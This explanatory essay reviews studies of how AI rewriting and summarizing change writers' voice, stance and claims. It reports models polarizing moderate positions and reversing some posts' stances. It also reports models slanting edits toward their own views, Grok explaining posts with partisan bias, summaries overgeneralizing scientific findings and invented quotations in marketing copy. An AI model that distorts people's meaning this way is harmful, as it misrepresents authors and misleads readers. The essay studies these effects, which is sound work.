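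Writers use function words in fairly steady personal proportions without thinking about it, so researchers rely heavily on them to identify who wrote an anonymous text. A reader would hardly notice an 8% drop in these words, but it removes some of the evidence of who wrote the text.

To compare markers with different units, van Nuenen used a standard measure of effect size, Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\text{average after rewriting} - \text{average before}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

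For most markers, the standard deviation measures how much the texts differ from one another. By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The average $d$ across the 13 markers, ignoring direction, was 0.60 for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini.

The models seem to move both informal and formal texts towards one style, somewhere between speech and official prose. Transcribed speech lost the most contractions, while recollections that were already formal gained a few.

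Van Nuenen also found that phrases such as "I walked" and "I saw" became rarer in people's stories, while phrases such as "looking back" became more common. Abstract nouns such as "realization" replaced words such as "because". This last change affects argument as well as voice, since removing "because" may also remove the stated reason for a claim.

The student essays changed in similar ways. When the models made general revisions, pronouns fell by 40 to 60% and adjectives rose by 57 to 90%, whereas the students' own revisions typically changed any part of speech by less than 5%. The models also used more emotional words, both positive and negative. One student had written that self-driving cars may sound like "some futuristic fabrication from Back to the Future". When asked to expand the essay, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote of "transforming what once seemed like futuristic fiction into a tangible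 reality", which drops the film reference and most of the student's personality.

Heavy users in the money-and-happiness trial noticed the loss themselves, rating their essays as much less in their own voice and somewhat less creative than people who wrote alone rated theirs. Light users gave about the same ratings as people without a model, but its style sometimes still appeared in their essays. One light user's draft mentioned "laughing at a great joke with family" as something that costs nothing. When the writer asked how to make the draft clearer, the model suggested "spending time with loved ones, witnessing breathtaking moments, or simply enjoying nature". The writer used this wording in the final essay, without the joke.

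### What a better instruction achieves

In van Nuenen's experiment, asking the model to keep the author's voice reduced the average effect size by 32%, from 1.11 to 0.76, which is still close to large. Most markers kept moving in the same direction. The exceptions were contractions and sentence length, which reversed for GPT-5.4 and Claude, so the models seem to have overcorrected slightly.

Asking the models to preserve the writer's voice worked better on what they add than on what they remove. It cut the increases in emotion words and word length by about 55%, but the losses of first-person pronouns and function words by only 10 to 15%. Sometimes the request backfired. One writer described messaging a stranger online who seemed unhappy, and said they like to keep everyone around them happy, "including strangers". Claude, told to preserve the voice, made it more literary, writing "Something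 inside me shifted" and "Maybe especially strangers."

Dropping the word "improve" from the prompt didn't reduce the effect. The average effect was 1.16 when the prompt only asked for a rewrite, slightly more than under the general request to improve. This isn't very surprising, since "rewrite" also invites changes to every sentence.

Abdulhai and colleagues report that models made large changes even when asked for minimal edits. But the "minimal" prompt in their appendix is "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count," which requests a rewrite and limits only its length. The models did rewrite the essays, replacing more vocabulary under this prompt than Claude 3.5 Haiku did in its general revisions. The result is therefore weak evidence of how models respond to an actual request for minimal edits.

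The grammar prompt, "Revise this essay for grammar", is a better test. Without the expert's comments, the study measured a shift of 0.039 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.051 for GPT-5 mini. Under the "minimal" prompt, the shifts were 0.347 and 0.240, about nine and five times as large. When the shift was measured with a second embedding model, adding the comments to the grammar prompt roughly tripled it. The comments addressed claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so they conflicted with a request to revise for grammar.

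Plain grammar requests therefore look considerably safer than the paper's summary suggests. They still carry some risk, because a model can reverse a sentence's meaning by swapping two words, a change that would barely affect an average. But limiting what the model may change seems to work better than asking it to improve everything while respecting the author's voice. Neither study tested the stricter instruction to correct errors and leave every other word unchanged.

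### Many writers in one style

If a model moves every text towards the same style, the writers become harder to tell apart. Van Nuenen tested this by having software match each rewritten story to its original using style alone. With 300 stories to choose from, guessing would succeed 0.3% of the time. The software correctly matched 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's. The low scores are hard to judge because the stories are short for this kind of test and nobody has run it on human edits of the same stories.

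*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of lost variety. *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in August 2026, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The study covers more than 880,000 texts, but models rewrote only several thousand of them. Most of the rest are Reddit stories, local news articles and abstracts of computer science papers from 2018 onwards, which the researchers used to track how much the complexity of people's writing varied from month to month.

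The variation fell in all three collections after the launch of ChatGPT, though it had already been falling in the abstracts. On Reddit and in the abstracts, rises in AI-written text tended to come before falls in variation, but the Reddit analysis allowed for delays of up to 20 months, which is rather long for a direct effect. The researchers found no such link in local news and suggest that editorial standards may have protected variation there, but those standards could also have made the articles more alike to begin with. Data like these can't show that AI caused the decline.

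Stronger evidence comes from a controlled test in which Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish or rephrase 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. Where the change was statistically significant, variation in complexity fell by 21 to 50%. The biggest drop came when Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit stories. There were exceptions, such as when Llama 3 was asked to fix the syntax and grammar of the abstracts and made them slightly more varied, although that increase could have been chance.

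The researchers also trained software to predict authors' traits, such as age group, sex and personality, from their original writing. Its accuracy score fell by about six points out of 100 on the rewritten versions. For age, the score dropped from 35 to 26, barely above the 24 that guessing would achieve. After rewriting, the software more often misclassified authors as older, male or less empathetic. An author might welcome the lower accuracy, since Sourati and colleagues point out that the same clues can help with surveillance or discrimination, but a young woman who wants to hide her age may not want to sound like an older man.

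Some of the study's other results are weaker than they sound. It reports that rewriting removed the known link between extraversion and pronoun use, but the correlation only fell from 0.064 to 0.055. The correlation was tiny to begin with, and this small drop took it below the threshold for statistical significance.

### Possible causes of the uniform style

Vague instructions are the best-tested explanation, and they account for part of the effect. The grammar prompt produced much smaller changes than a request to rewrite, and a request to preserve the voice removed about a third of the stylistic change. But vagueness explains only why a model has room to make changes, not why models from three companies make the same ones.

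Van Nuenen repeated part of his experiment with different settings for how randomly the software picks each word, including no randomness at all. The pattern of changes stayed almost identical, so chance in word choice doesn't explain it.

Another possible explanation is that models usually regenerate the whole text, so any sentence can change. None of the three studies tested this directly. A test could give a model the same essay and instruction twice, asking once for a complete new version and once for a list of replacements. The grammar results suggest that regeneration alone doesn't explain the changes, because a model that regenerates the whole essay to fix its grammar has just as many chances to change it, yet those essays changed much less.

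Sourati and colleagues partly blame the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text and so comes to favour common patterns. Van Nuenen's results fit this in one respect, since the rewrites were easier for GPT-2, an older model, to predict than the originals. But a model that just favoured common words would presumably make people's vocabulary plainer, and these models made it more varied, as if to avoid repetition.

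Abdulhai and colleagues also suspect a later stage, in which a company trains the model on people's judgements of its answers, as do Sourati and colleagues. The people who judge an edited essay usually don't know its author, so they can say whether it reads well but not whether it sounds like her. A model trained this way might well learn to write prose that appeals to most readers, with more emotion and more statistics, whoever the author is. This seems the most plausible explanation for the style the models share, but the three studies didn't test it, which would require comparing the same model's edits before and after this stage. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a finding by Murthy, Ullman and Hu that such training makes models' concepts less diverse, which is suggestive but isn't about editing. Van Nuenen says his experiment can't separate the possible causes.

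Future models may also learn from text that earlier models wrote. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a review by some of the same researchers as the 880,000-text study, cites evidence that training on such text reduces diversity and that adding randomness doesn't restore it.

Given the same prompt, GPT-5.4 changed the stories less than half as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro did, so a company's choices evidently affect how much its model alters a text.

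### Satisfied writers and human editors

Many people want their prose changed. Heavy users in the trial were about as satisfied with their essays as people who wrote alone, even though they knew the essays didn't sound like them. This needn't be a paradox, though Abdulhai and colleagues call it one. Someone paid $8 to write an essay on a set topic may care more about having a decent essay than about sounding like themselves, though a memoirist probably wouldn't.

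One of van Nuenen's stories came from an interview with the chief financial officer of a health insurer, who talked about what costs are "gonna be" next year. Gemini changed this to "accurately forecasting healthcare costs for the upcoming year". The officer might welcome that edit in a company newsletter, but in an oral history archive it would erase the officer's own way of speaking, which the interviewer had gone to record.

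The studies don't show that AI models alter texts more than human editors do. Abdulhai and colleagues compared the models with students revising their own work, who probably kept more of their own sentences than an outsider would have. The other two studies compared rewrites only with the originals. A fairer test would give the same drafts to models and professional copy editors. Some of the copy editors would surely impose a style of their own, as Emily Dickinson's first editors did when they regularized her dashes. But a writer who dislikes one editor's taste can look for another editor, while a writer who switches from ChatGPT to Gemini may find much the same style imposed more heavily.

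A further objection is that some of the models were small or old:

| Study | Models tested | What the requests were |
|---|---|---|
| Abdulhai and colleagues, trial | GPT-4o mini | Whatever participants typed |
| Abdulhai and colleagues, student essays | GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku | General revision, "minimal" rewrite, grammar, completion, expansion |
| van Nuenen | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Improve, rewrite, improve while keeping the voice |
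| Sourati and colleagues | GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B, Gemini Pro | Twelve prompts, such as rephrase, polish and fix grammar |

The objection is strong against the trial and Sourati and colleagues, whose models were out of date well before the journal published the results. It is weaker against van Nuenen, who used recent models from all three companies and still found large effects. But companies replace their models every few months, so even his figures may not describe how a chatbot changes a story at the end of 2026.

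### Authors' complaints about their publishers

In all these experiments, people either chose to use a model or had long before handed over their text for research. A novelist whose publisher uses a model has less say. In October 2026, Wired published interviews with bestselling authors who complained anonymously about AI at the five largest American publishers. According to The A.V. Club's *Read This*, one said that marketing copy for a novel had included quotations that weren't in the book, and that the publisher "gaslit" the author about it. Others had the impression that publishers were letting AI do their work, including "making revisions that don't entirely make sense".

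That phrase is the only part of the account that concerns editing, and it describes a suspicion. Human editors also make revisions that don't make sense. Most of the evidence is about publicity. International Business Times UK's *Publishers Accused of Using AI Behind the Scenes as Authors Face Scrutiny* (2026) reports that employees at three major publishers described AI being used in marketing and communications. The invented quotations are still serious because they attribute sentences to a novelist who didn't write them, much as Ars Technica did to Scott Shambaugh.

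In June 2025 a group of authors published an open letter asking publishers not to replace their staff, wholly or partly, with AI tools. Michigan Public (2025) reported that more than 1,100 people signed the accompanying petition within a day. Later that year, a Book Industry Study Group survey found that nearly half of people working in the book trade used AI tools for work and that 98% had significant concerns about them, according to Publishers Weekly.

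Macmillan, one of the five publishers, told Wired that its leadership had given no directive to use Google's Gemini "for any part of the publishing process". An editor there could still choose to paste a chapter into it.

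## How AI rewriting shifts a writer's stance

The experiments on essays and personal stories mostly measured wording, so they don't show how often a rewrite changes the opinion in a text. Two studies measured this more directly. Liu and colleagues tested whether a position survives when one person uses a model to write it up and another uses a model to read it. Tsirtsis and colleagues had models improve existing social media posts and checked which way the opinions moved.

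### Writing a position up and reading it back

Liu and colleagues used 112 debate topics, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and five possible positions on each, from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly". In one call, a model received a topic and a position and wrote an argument of at most 100 words that fitted the position without naming it. In a separate call, the same model received only the topic and the argument, and picked the position the argument seemed to take. The researchers repeated this procedure 100 times for each combination of topic and starting position.

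The results for each topic form a transition matrix, a table with five rows and five columns. The entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that the second call picks position $j$ when the first call started from position $i$. If every position survived, the diagonal would contain only ones and the rest of the table only zeros. The stance preservation rate (SPR) is the average of the diagonal,

$$\text{SPR} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} T_{ii},$$

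which the researchers then average over all the topics. Random guessing would score 0.2. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

| Starting position | Recovered | Where the rest went |
|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 0.996 | Almost no errors |
| Agree | 0.147 | 0.777 to "Agree strongly", 0.076 to the opposite side |
| Neutral | 0.703 | 0.297 to one side or the other |
| Disagree | 0.136 | 0.863 to "Disagree strongly" |
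| Disagree strongly | 0.982 | About 0.01 each to "Disagree" and to the opposite side |

The five recovery rates average 0.593. The other eight models scored between 0.438 and 0.686, and the best was GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model.

### Why moderate positions fare worst

Liu and colleagues call the most common error polarization, in which a moderate position becomes a strong one on the same side. It accounted for about four-fifths of GPT-5.4's errors. Most of the others were deviations from neutrality, in which a neutral argument becomes one that favors a side. Flipping, in which the position switches to the opposite side, was rare for GPT-5.4 but made up 18% of all results for GPT-3.5-turbo.

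Strong positions are already at the end of the scale, so they can't polarize. "Agree strongly" scores 0.996 partly because GPT-5.4 gives that answer for most arguments in favour, including those that started from plain "Agree".

The task also makes moderate positions hard to express. Someone who mildly favours a higher fuel tax would give much the same reasons as someone who strongly favours it, but would mostly differ in the doubts they admit, and a 100-word argument has little room for doubts. When Liu and colleagues read some of the arguments, they noticed that even when models do include doubts, the second call sometimes mistakes this caution for opposition. They also noticed more reversals on topics containing words like "ban", where disagreeing involves a kind of double negative.

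### Does the drift come from the writing or the reading?

To separate drift in writing from errors in reading, Liu and colleagues asked nine people to label 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments on the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned", 20 for each starting position. They treated the majority's label as the argument's real position. By that standard, 26 arguments had drifted from their starting position when the model wrote them, and the model misread 53, including some of those 26.

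The human majority judged all 20 arguments written from "Disagree" to be moderate, but the model labeled every one "Disagree strongly", so the error was in the model's reading of the text. For the 20 written from "Agree", the error was in the text itself, which argued against abandoning AI. One began, "AI should not be abandoned, but its use should be approached carefully." This probably happened because "abandon" is absolute, so a milder version of "we should abandon AI" easily turns into "we should regulate AI", which is a different position. The model wasn't avoiding the topic, since it had no trouble arguing strongly for abandonment.

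Individual people matched the majority 74% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did 47% of the time. The comparison slightly favours the people, because each person's vote counted towards the majority. It also covers only one topic.

Some of the disagreement comes from vague labels, because people differ on where "Agree" ends and "Agree strongly" begins. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 129 people judged which of two versions of a text sounded more certain. Their agreement was only about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even careful human readers therefore probably couldn't reach an SPR of 1.

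Liu and colleagues point out that if the labels were merely hard to tell apart, strong positions should come back as moderate about as often as moderate ones come back as strong. For GPT-5.4, polarization, the shift from moderate to strong, was over 100 times as common as the opposite shift. This rules out random confusion, but the second call may apply "strongly" more freely than people do, as it did with the "Disagree" arguments. That would produce polarization without any fault in the text.

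A coarser score avoids the problem by counting only whether a position stayed for, neutral or against. Based on figures from Liu and colleagues, this raises GPT-5.4's score from 0.593 to about 0.92. The model usually preserves which side the writer is on, but not how firmly they hold their position. That loss matters because someone who said "on balance, yes" may not want to defend "absolutely" in public.

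*Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) found that controlled rewordings of a political text can change a model's judgement of its stance even when they preserve its meaning, though negations and opposites had the largest effects.

### When people do the reading

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) used human readers in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In the study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. For each proposal, a model wrote its own version from the person's numerical rating, bullet points or finished paragraph. The writers could edit the model's version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed only 23% of these versions.

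About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On a scale of 0 to 100, the AI versions made their writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. Because these ratings came from people, model error can't explain the differences, so at least some of the polarization is in the text. But 4.5 points is a much smaller effect than one might expect from an SPR of 0.593.

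The models also changed readers' impressions less when they had more of the writer's own words. Across 20 measures, the average change was 10.5 points when a model had only the rating and 6.0 when it had a whole paragraph to improve. The first call in Liu and colleagues' experiment resembles the rating-only case because it includes a label but no draft, so their figures probably overstate how much a finished text would change.

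AI rewriting can make a draft sound more certain. Belem and colleagues asked five models to rephrase single sentences from research papers and radiology reports, and most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to increase certainty as to reduce it. One report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, but the paraphrase gave it as the explanation. AI help can also weaken opinions, as in the neutral essays on money and happiness that heavy AI users produced.

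### What reduced the drift

Liu and colleagues first tried simple remedies on GPT-4o-mini, which had an SPR of 0.570. They shuffled the order of the answers, added worked examples, spelled out the labels, and told the model to check its work against the position, a step they call reflection. None made a meaningful difference.

Reflection helped GPT-5.4 a little more, raising its SPR from 0.593 to 0.613. Asking it to check its work as an impartial third party raised this to 0.637. Also setting its reasoning effort to medium, so that it worked through the task before answering, raised SPR to 0.775. Recovery of "Agree" went from 0.147 to 0.722, and of "Disagree" from 0.136 to 0.666. The researchers never tested the extra reasoning alone, so it isn't clear how much the reflection contributed.

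The improvement was almost entirely in strength, and on the coarser score the improved version did no better than the original, at about 0.91. Recovery of "Neutral" fell from 0.703 to 0.607, so the setting that did best overall would be worse for a writer who wants to sound undecided.

Röttger and colleagues added a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's position. The increase in extremeness fell from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference that could have been due to chance. They also had the model write several versions, used two other models to predict how readers would see the position in each version and in the writer's own paragraph, and chose the closest match. This cut the increase to 3.4 points.

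The writers liked the more accurate versions less, preferring the AI paragraph to their own 49% of the time with the correction and 59% without it. The correction also made them seem less confident and clear, which were qualities they had wanted to convey. Companies that train models on users' preferences therefore have little incentive to fix the problem. Warning writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme didn't help either, because they edited the text no more often and liked it just as much.

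### Posts that move in one direction

Polarization makes supporters sound more supportive and opponents more opposed, so across a balanced group it may roughly cancel out. Tsirtsis and colleagues looked for a shift that doesn't cancel out because the model moves people on both sides towards the same view. They gave nine models human-written posts and arguments on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. They instructed the models to keep "the user's voice and meaning".

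The researchers scored each text's opinion from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing its embedding with the average embedding of texts that people had labeled as in favour and the average embedding of those labeled as against. Texts closer to the in-favour average scored higher. The researchers combined the scores from five embedding models, giving more weight to the more accurate models. The combined method put about 87% of human-written posts on the correct side.

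A post's shift is its score after the edit minus its score before. On most topics, all nine models shifted posts in one direction on average. Google's Gemma 3 12B, for example, made posts more favourable to feminism, abortion rights and action on climate change, and less favourable to atheism.

The scores measure how confidently the software can classify a post, which isn't quite the same as how strongly its author feels. Making a vague post clearer will move its score away from the middle. But this should happen on both sides, so it doesn't easily explain an average shift in one direction.

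Gemma also made posts more favourable to both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, which looks more like a tendency to sound positive than a party preference. The same tendency might explain the shift away from atheism, because many posts in favour of atheism mock religion, and a more polite version mocks it less. One post insisting that Jesus "wasn't real" became a tribute to his "undeniable" impact on history.

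The main analysis leaves out posts whose stance was reversed, because their writers presumably wouldn't publish them. These reversals were common and lopsided. Gemma turned 61% of the posts against feminism into posts in favour, but only 0.4% of the posts in favour into posts against. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the one closed model in the test, the figures were 19% and 0.9%. Some of these reversals are surely classification errors, since the software that classified the posts was only 82% accurate on feminism.

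Other shifts are misreadings. A sarcastic post described ice cracking in summer as "SO ALARMING" and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral 3 8B, a small model from the French company Mistral, rewrote it as a sincere warning about thinning Arctic ice with the hashtag #ClimateAction. Readers also took Defoe's ironic 1702 pamphlet literally, but nobody republished it under his name with the irony removed.

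The researchers also asked the models for their own views on each topic and scored the answers in the same way. The correlation between a model's stated view and the direction of its edits was 0.41, so stated views account for roughly a sixth (0.41² ≈ 0.17) of the variation in the shifts. Atheism is a clear exception, because the models' statements favored it but their edits shifted posts against it. Asking a model for its opinions is therefore a poor substitute for testing its edits.

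### From one edit to a whole network

A small shift in one post may not matter much, but people also form their opinions partly by reading other people's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied this with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard mathematical model of social influence. In each round, every person's new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion and what they read from others:

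$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda x_i(0) + (1-\lambda)\sum_j W_{ij}\, f(x_j(t)).$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is person $i$'s opinion in round $t$, $\lambda$ is the weight on the original opinion, and $W_{ij}$ is person $j$'s share of the influence on person $i$. The function $f$ is the AI edit. In its simplest version,

$$f(x) = mx + (1-m)v,$$

where $v$ is the position that the AI treats as neutral, meaning that it leaves posts at $v$ unchanged and moves all others towards it. A smaller $m$ means a stronger pull.

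Suppose everyone starts at 0.30, mildly against some proposal, with $m = 0.8$, $v = 0.7$ and $\lambda = 0.2$. One edit makes a post read as $0.8 \times 0.30 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.38$. Everyone reads posts at 0.38 and moves to $0.2 \times 0.30 + 0.8 \times 0.38 = 0.364$. Their next posts start from 0.364, and the edit raises them again, to about 0.43. The average opinion reaches 0.405 after the second round and 0.431 after the third. It settles where another round changes nothing:

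$$x = 0.2 \times 0.30 + 0.8\,(0.8x + 0.14), \quad \text{so} \quad x = \frac{0.172}{0.36} \approx 0.48.$$

Without the edit, everyone would have stayed at 0.30. The final shift is 0.18, about 2.2 times the 0.08 that a single edit adds. The edited posts read as 0.52, so an outsider would see a slight majority in favour of a proposal that everybody still slightly opposes.

The result depends heavily on how much weight people give their original opinion. With a weight of 0.5, the average settles at about 0.37, a smaller shift than a single edit makes to a post.

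The example assumes that everyone uses the same AI for every post and that the AI never changes. It also assumes that readers take edited posts at face value, always move towards what they read, and never hear an unedited opinion. Real people may discount posts that sound like AI, or hear unedited opinions in conversation. The simple version of $f$ also moves every opinion towards $v$, so it can't represent polarization, where positions on both sides move outwards.

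Tsirtsis and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions in simulations on real networks, including one of about 81,000 Twitter accounts. They estimated the edits from Gemma's rewrites and had 60% of users adopt them. On abortion, the long-run shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the average shift from one edit. *AI writing tools don't always preserve meaning* (Price, 2026) gives 9.2, which comes from an earlier version of the study. The opinions in the simulations weren't real, so the results show that amplification is possible but not whether it has happened.

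### One instruction in X's "Explain this post"

A platform can also shape how readers understand a post without changing its words. The "Explain this post" button on X uses the chatbot Grok to write three short points of context. Tsirtsis and colleagues applied the feature's published instructions to 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. They made each request five times and had GPT-5.4 classify the resulting 1,170 points.

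For posts favoring abortion rights, 35% of Grok's points supported the author's position and 10% opposed it. For posts opposing abortion, most points supported the author's position and only 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated measurements, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support an anti-abortion post than one favoring abortion rights.

The researchers removed each of the four guidelines in the instructions in turn. Only one had a clear effect on the bias: "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective." ("Based" is internet slang for boldly unconcerned with what others think.) Including it added about 20 points to the gap, and without it the remaining bias was no longer statistically significant. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so its author may not have foreseen the effect.

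The audit covers only posts from 2016 on one topic. Liu and colleagues also found that GPT-5.4 classifies stance imperfectly, although sorting single sentences into for, against and neutral is easier than rating how strongly an argument agrees. A one-sided explanation can still be faithful. Someone who opposes abortion could find Grok's supporting points a good account of what they meant. But it is unfair that authors on one side get more help making their case than authors on the other.

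Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that European law would prevent AI systems from slanting edits or explanations. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess risks to public debate, but it's unclear whether such a slant would count as one. The team could trace the bias to a single guideline only because the instructions are public.

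## Summaries and headlines that replace the author's account

When Grok explains a post on X, readers can still see the post. But people often read a summary instead of the source, so they have nothing to compare it with.

A summary has to leave out most of its source, so it needs a different standard from an edit. It should be judged by whether the omissions change the point.

Measures that ignore this difference give odd results. *Focus On Facts* (2026) trained an embedding model to reward texts that keep nearly every fact, then tested it on 1,600 news summaries that experts had rated for consistency with the source articles. Before the training, the model's scores correlated weakly with the experts' ratings, at 0.21. Afterward the correlation was 0.02, perhaps because the new model gave good summaries lower scores for leaving things out.

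### Five kinds of error

The examples in this table come from Android Authority's reporting on Google's news feed and from two studies, *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) and *Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented content | The headline "Steam Machine price revealed" appears on a story that gives no price |
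| Dropped qualification | A diabetes drug that beat a placebo over 26 weeks, at two stated doses, becomes "effective and safe" |
| Claim made too general | Coffee "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats in one trial, so coffee "does not" cause them |
| Changed emphasis | A narrator desperately needs money, and the summary omits the medical crisis that put her in debt |
| Lost subtext | "The cold settled into me" implies that the narrator died, but the summary has the narrator decide to stay on the summit |

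The categories overlap, since dropping a limit on a claim usually makes it more general. Invented content is the easiest to catch, because a checker can compare each sentence of the summary with the source. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) provides labels for checking summaries of novels this way, covering material from outside the text, wrong names or numbers, wrong relations between things, and sentences that contradict the text altogether. Omissions are harder to catch because they leave no sentence to label. A summary that leaves out the medical debt could make a desperate woman look greedy even if every line is accurate.

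### Scientific findings without their limits

Peters and Chin-Yee asked ten models to summarize abstracts from leading medical and general science journals. Three of the models also summarized 100 full medical articles. Varying the prompts and settings and repeating the tests produced 4,900 summaries.

The researchers then checked each text's conclusions for three features. The first was the generic, a statement about a whole category without a word like "some" or "most", such as "parental warmth is protective". The second was the present tense, which extends a result beyond the people studied. The third was a recommendation to act. They counted a text as generalized if it had any of these. Because they compared summaries with their sources, they didn't penalize models for generalizations the scientists had already made.

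Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalized conclusion. These are the shares for the summaries by the newer models:

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Peters and Chin-Yee report that Llama 3.3's summaries were 39 times as likely as the abstracts to generalize, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the summaries actually generalized about four and a half times as often. They also recommend Claude because its summaries didn't differ significantly from the abstracts, although the rate still rose from 20% to 40% with Claude 3.7, which isn't very reassuring.

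Across the models, asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may have worked like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test this. Setting the randomness of word choice to its minimum cut the odds by 76%, but many chatbots don't let users change that setting.

The researchers compared the models' summaries of full articles with those in NEJM Journal Watch, where medical experts summarize new studies for other experts. The experts' summaries generalized about as much as the articles themselves, so brevity alone doesn't force a writer to overstate. The models' odds of generalizing were nearly five times those of the experts. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* overgeneralized this result by attributing it to "versions of ChatGPT,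 Llama and DeepSeek" in an analysis of 4,900 summaries. The comparison used only 600 summaries and didn't include Llama.

The study defines overgeneralization strictly. It counted DeepSeek's statement that bariatric surgery "is associated" with less cancer among adults with obesity, because the abstract said "was associated". Few readers would feel misled by that change. Top medical journals often prefer the past tense, so the study partly measures how often chatbots depart from a house style. The diabetes example in the table is more serious, because the abstract also specified which young patients took the drug and noted that it had no effect on their body mass index, and a doctor would need to know both.

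Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with the models of late 2026. In the closest follow-up, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) studied how broadly people interpret such claims. They showed research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine, and collected 100 responses from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". Laypeople thought the generics applied more widely than most scientists did, and found them more credible. The models gave even higher ratings, although the researchers had predicted that laypeople would give the highest.

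A model's rating of a sentence doesn't show how the model would summarize a paper. But the human ratings suggest that a generic claim can mislead even when the author wrote it. A cardiologist may understand "statins reduce the risk" as a claim about some patients, while a patient may assume it applies to her.

Authors can also cause overconfidence through their abstracts. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a model usually interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. The study tested one model on one publisher's journals. If the pattern is common, a chatbot that can't get past a paywall may overstate a study even when it follows the author's abstract closely.

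### Stories judged by their authors

Fiction is a harder test because an author may only imply much of what they mean. *Reading Subtext* had GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B summarize 25 unpublished short stories around the start of 2024, and the nine writers judged the summaries of their own work. The stories had not appeared online, so the models couldn't repeat what critics had said about them.

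The writers rated 44% of GPT-4's summaries as fully faithful, 30% of Claude's and 8% of Llama's. One summary described an ending as contentment when the writer had intended contemplation. Another missed that a narrator who "felt warm in the cheeks" was attracted to a man called Arkady. All three models did worse on stories with unreliable narrators, though GPT-4 only slightly. One such narrator says he wants a "small, normal life" and thinks a girl he has met is just like him. GPT-4's summary presented their shared desire for a simple life as fact, although the writer meant readers to doubt the narrator.

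Some writers were impressed, including one who said a summary "did analysis that even I—the writer—hadn't done!" That analysis may be what Hirsch calls significance rather than meaning, so it would belong in a review but not in an account of what the writer intended. Other writers complained that the models had copied distinctive phrases from their stories without quotation marks.

Authors know what they meant, but they may be poor judges of whether they conveyed it. Levinson would ask whether an informed reader would understand "The cold settled into me" as a death. Subbiah and colleagues had no independent readers of the stories, so some of the errors they counted may be due to hints too faint for anyone to catch.

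*FABLES* (2024) instead used people who had read the whole books to check the summaries for unfaithful claims and omissions. Peters and Chin-Yee cite its finding that Claude was more faithful than GPT. The models in both studies are long out of date.

The closest recent results cover a wider range of texts but don't use authors as judges. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models. The sources included very long documents, science writing and European legal texts. Three crowd workers assessed each summary without knowing where it came from, and they ranked the human summary above a given model's 66 to 90% of the time. On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness. GPT and Claude scored slightly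 higher for coherence, so their summaries could easily seem better to someone who hasn't read the source.

The models also condensed the source less than people did and followed its order more closely. Reorganizing the material more freely may have helped people bring out what mattered most.

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues found that human summarizers more often add true background from outside the source on purpose, while models more often make things up. The researchers therefore checked claims against outside knowledge as well as the source, and gave credit for true additions. That is reasonable if the aim is to inform readers, but an author could still object to a summary that attributes to her a fact she never mentioned, even if the fact is true.

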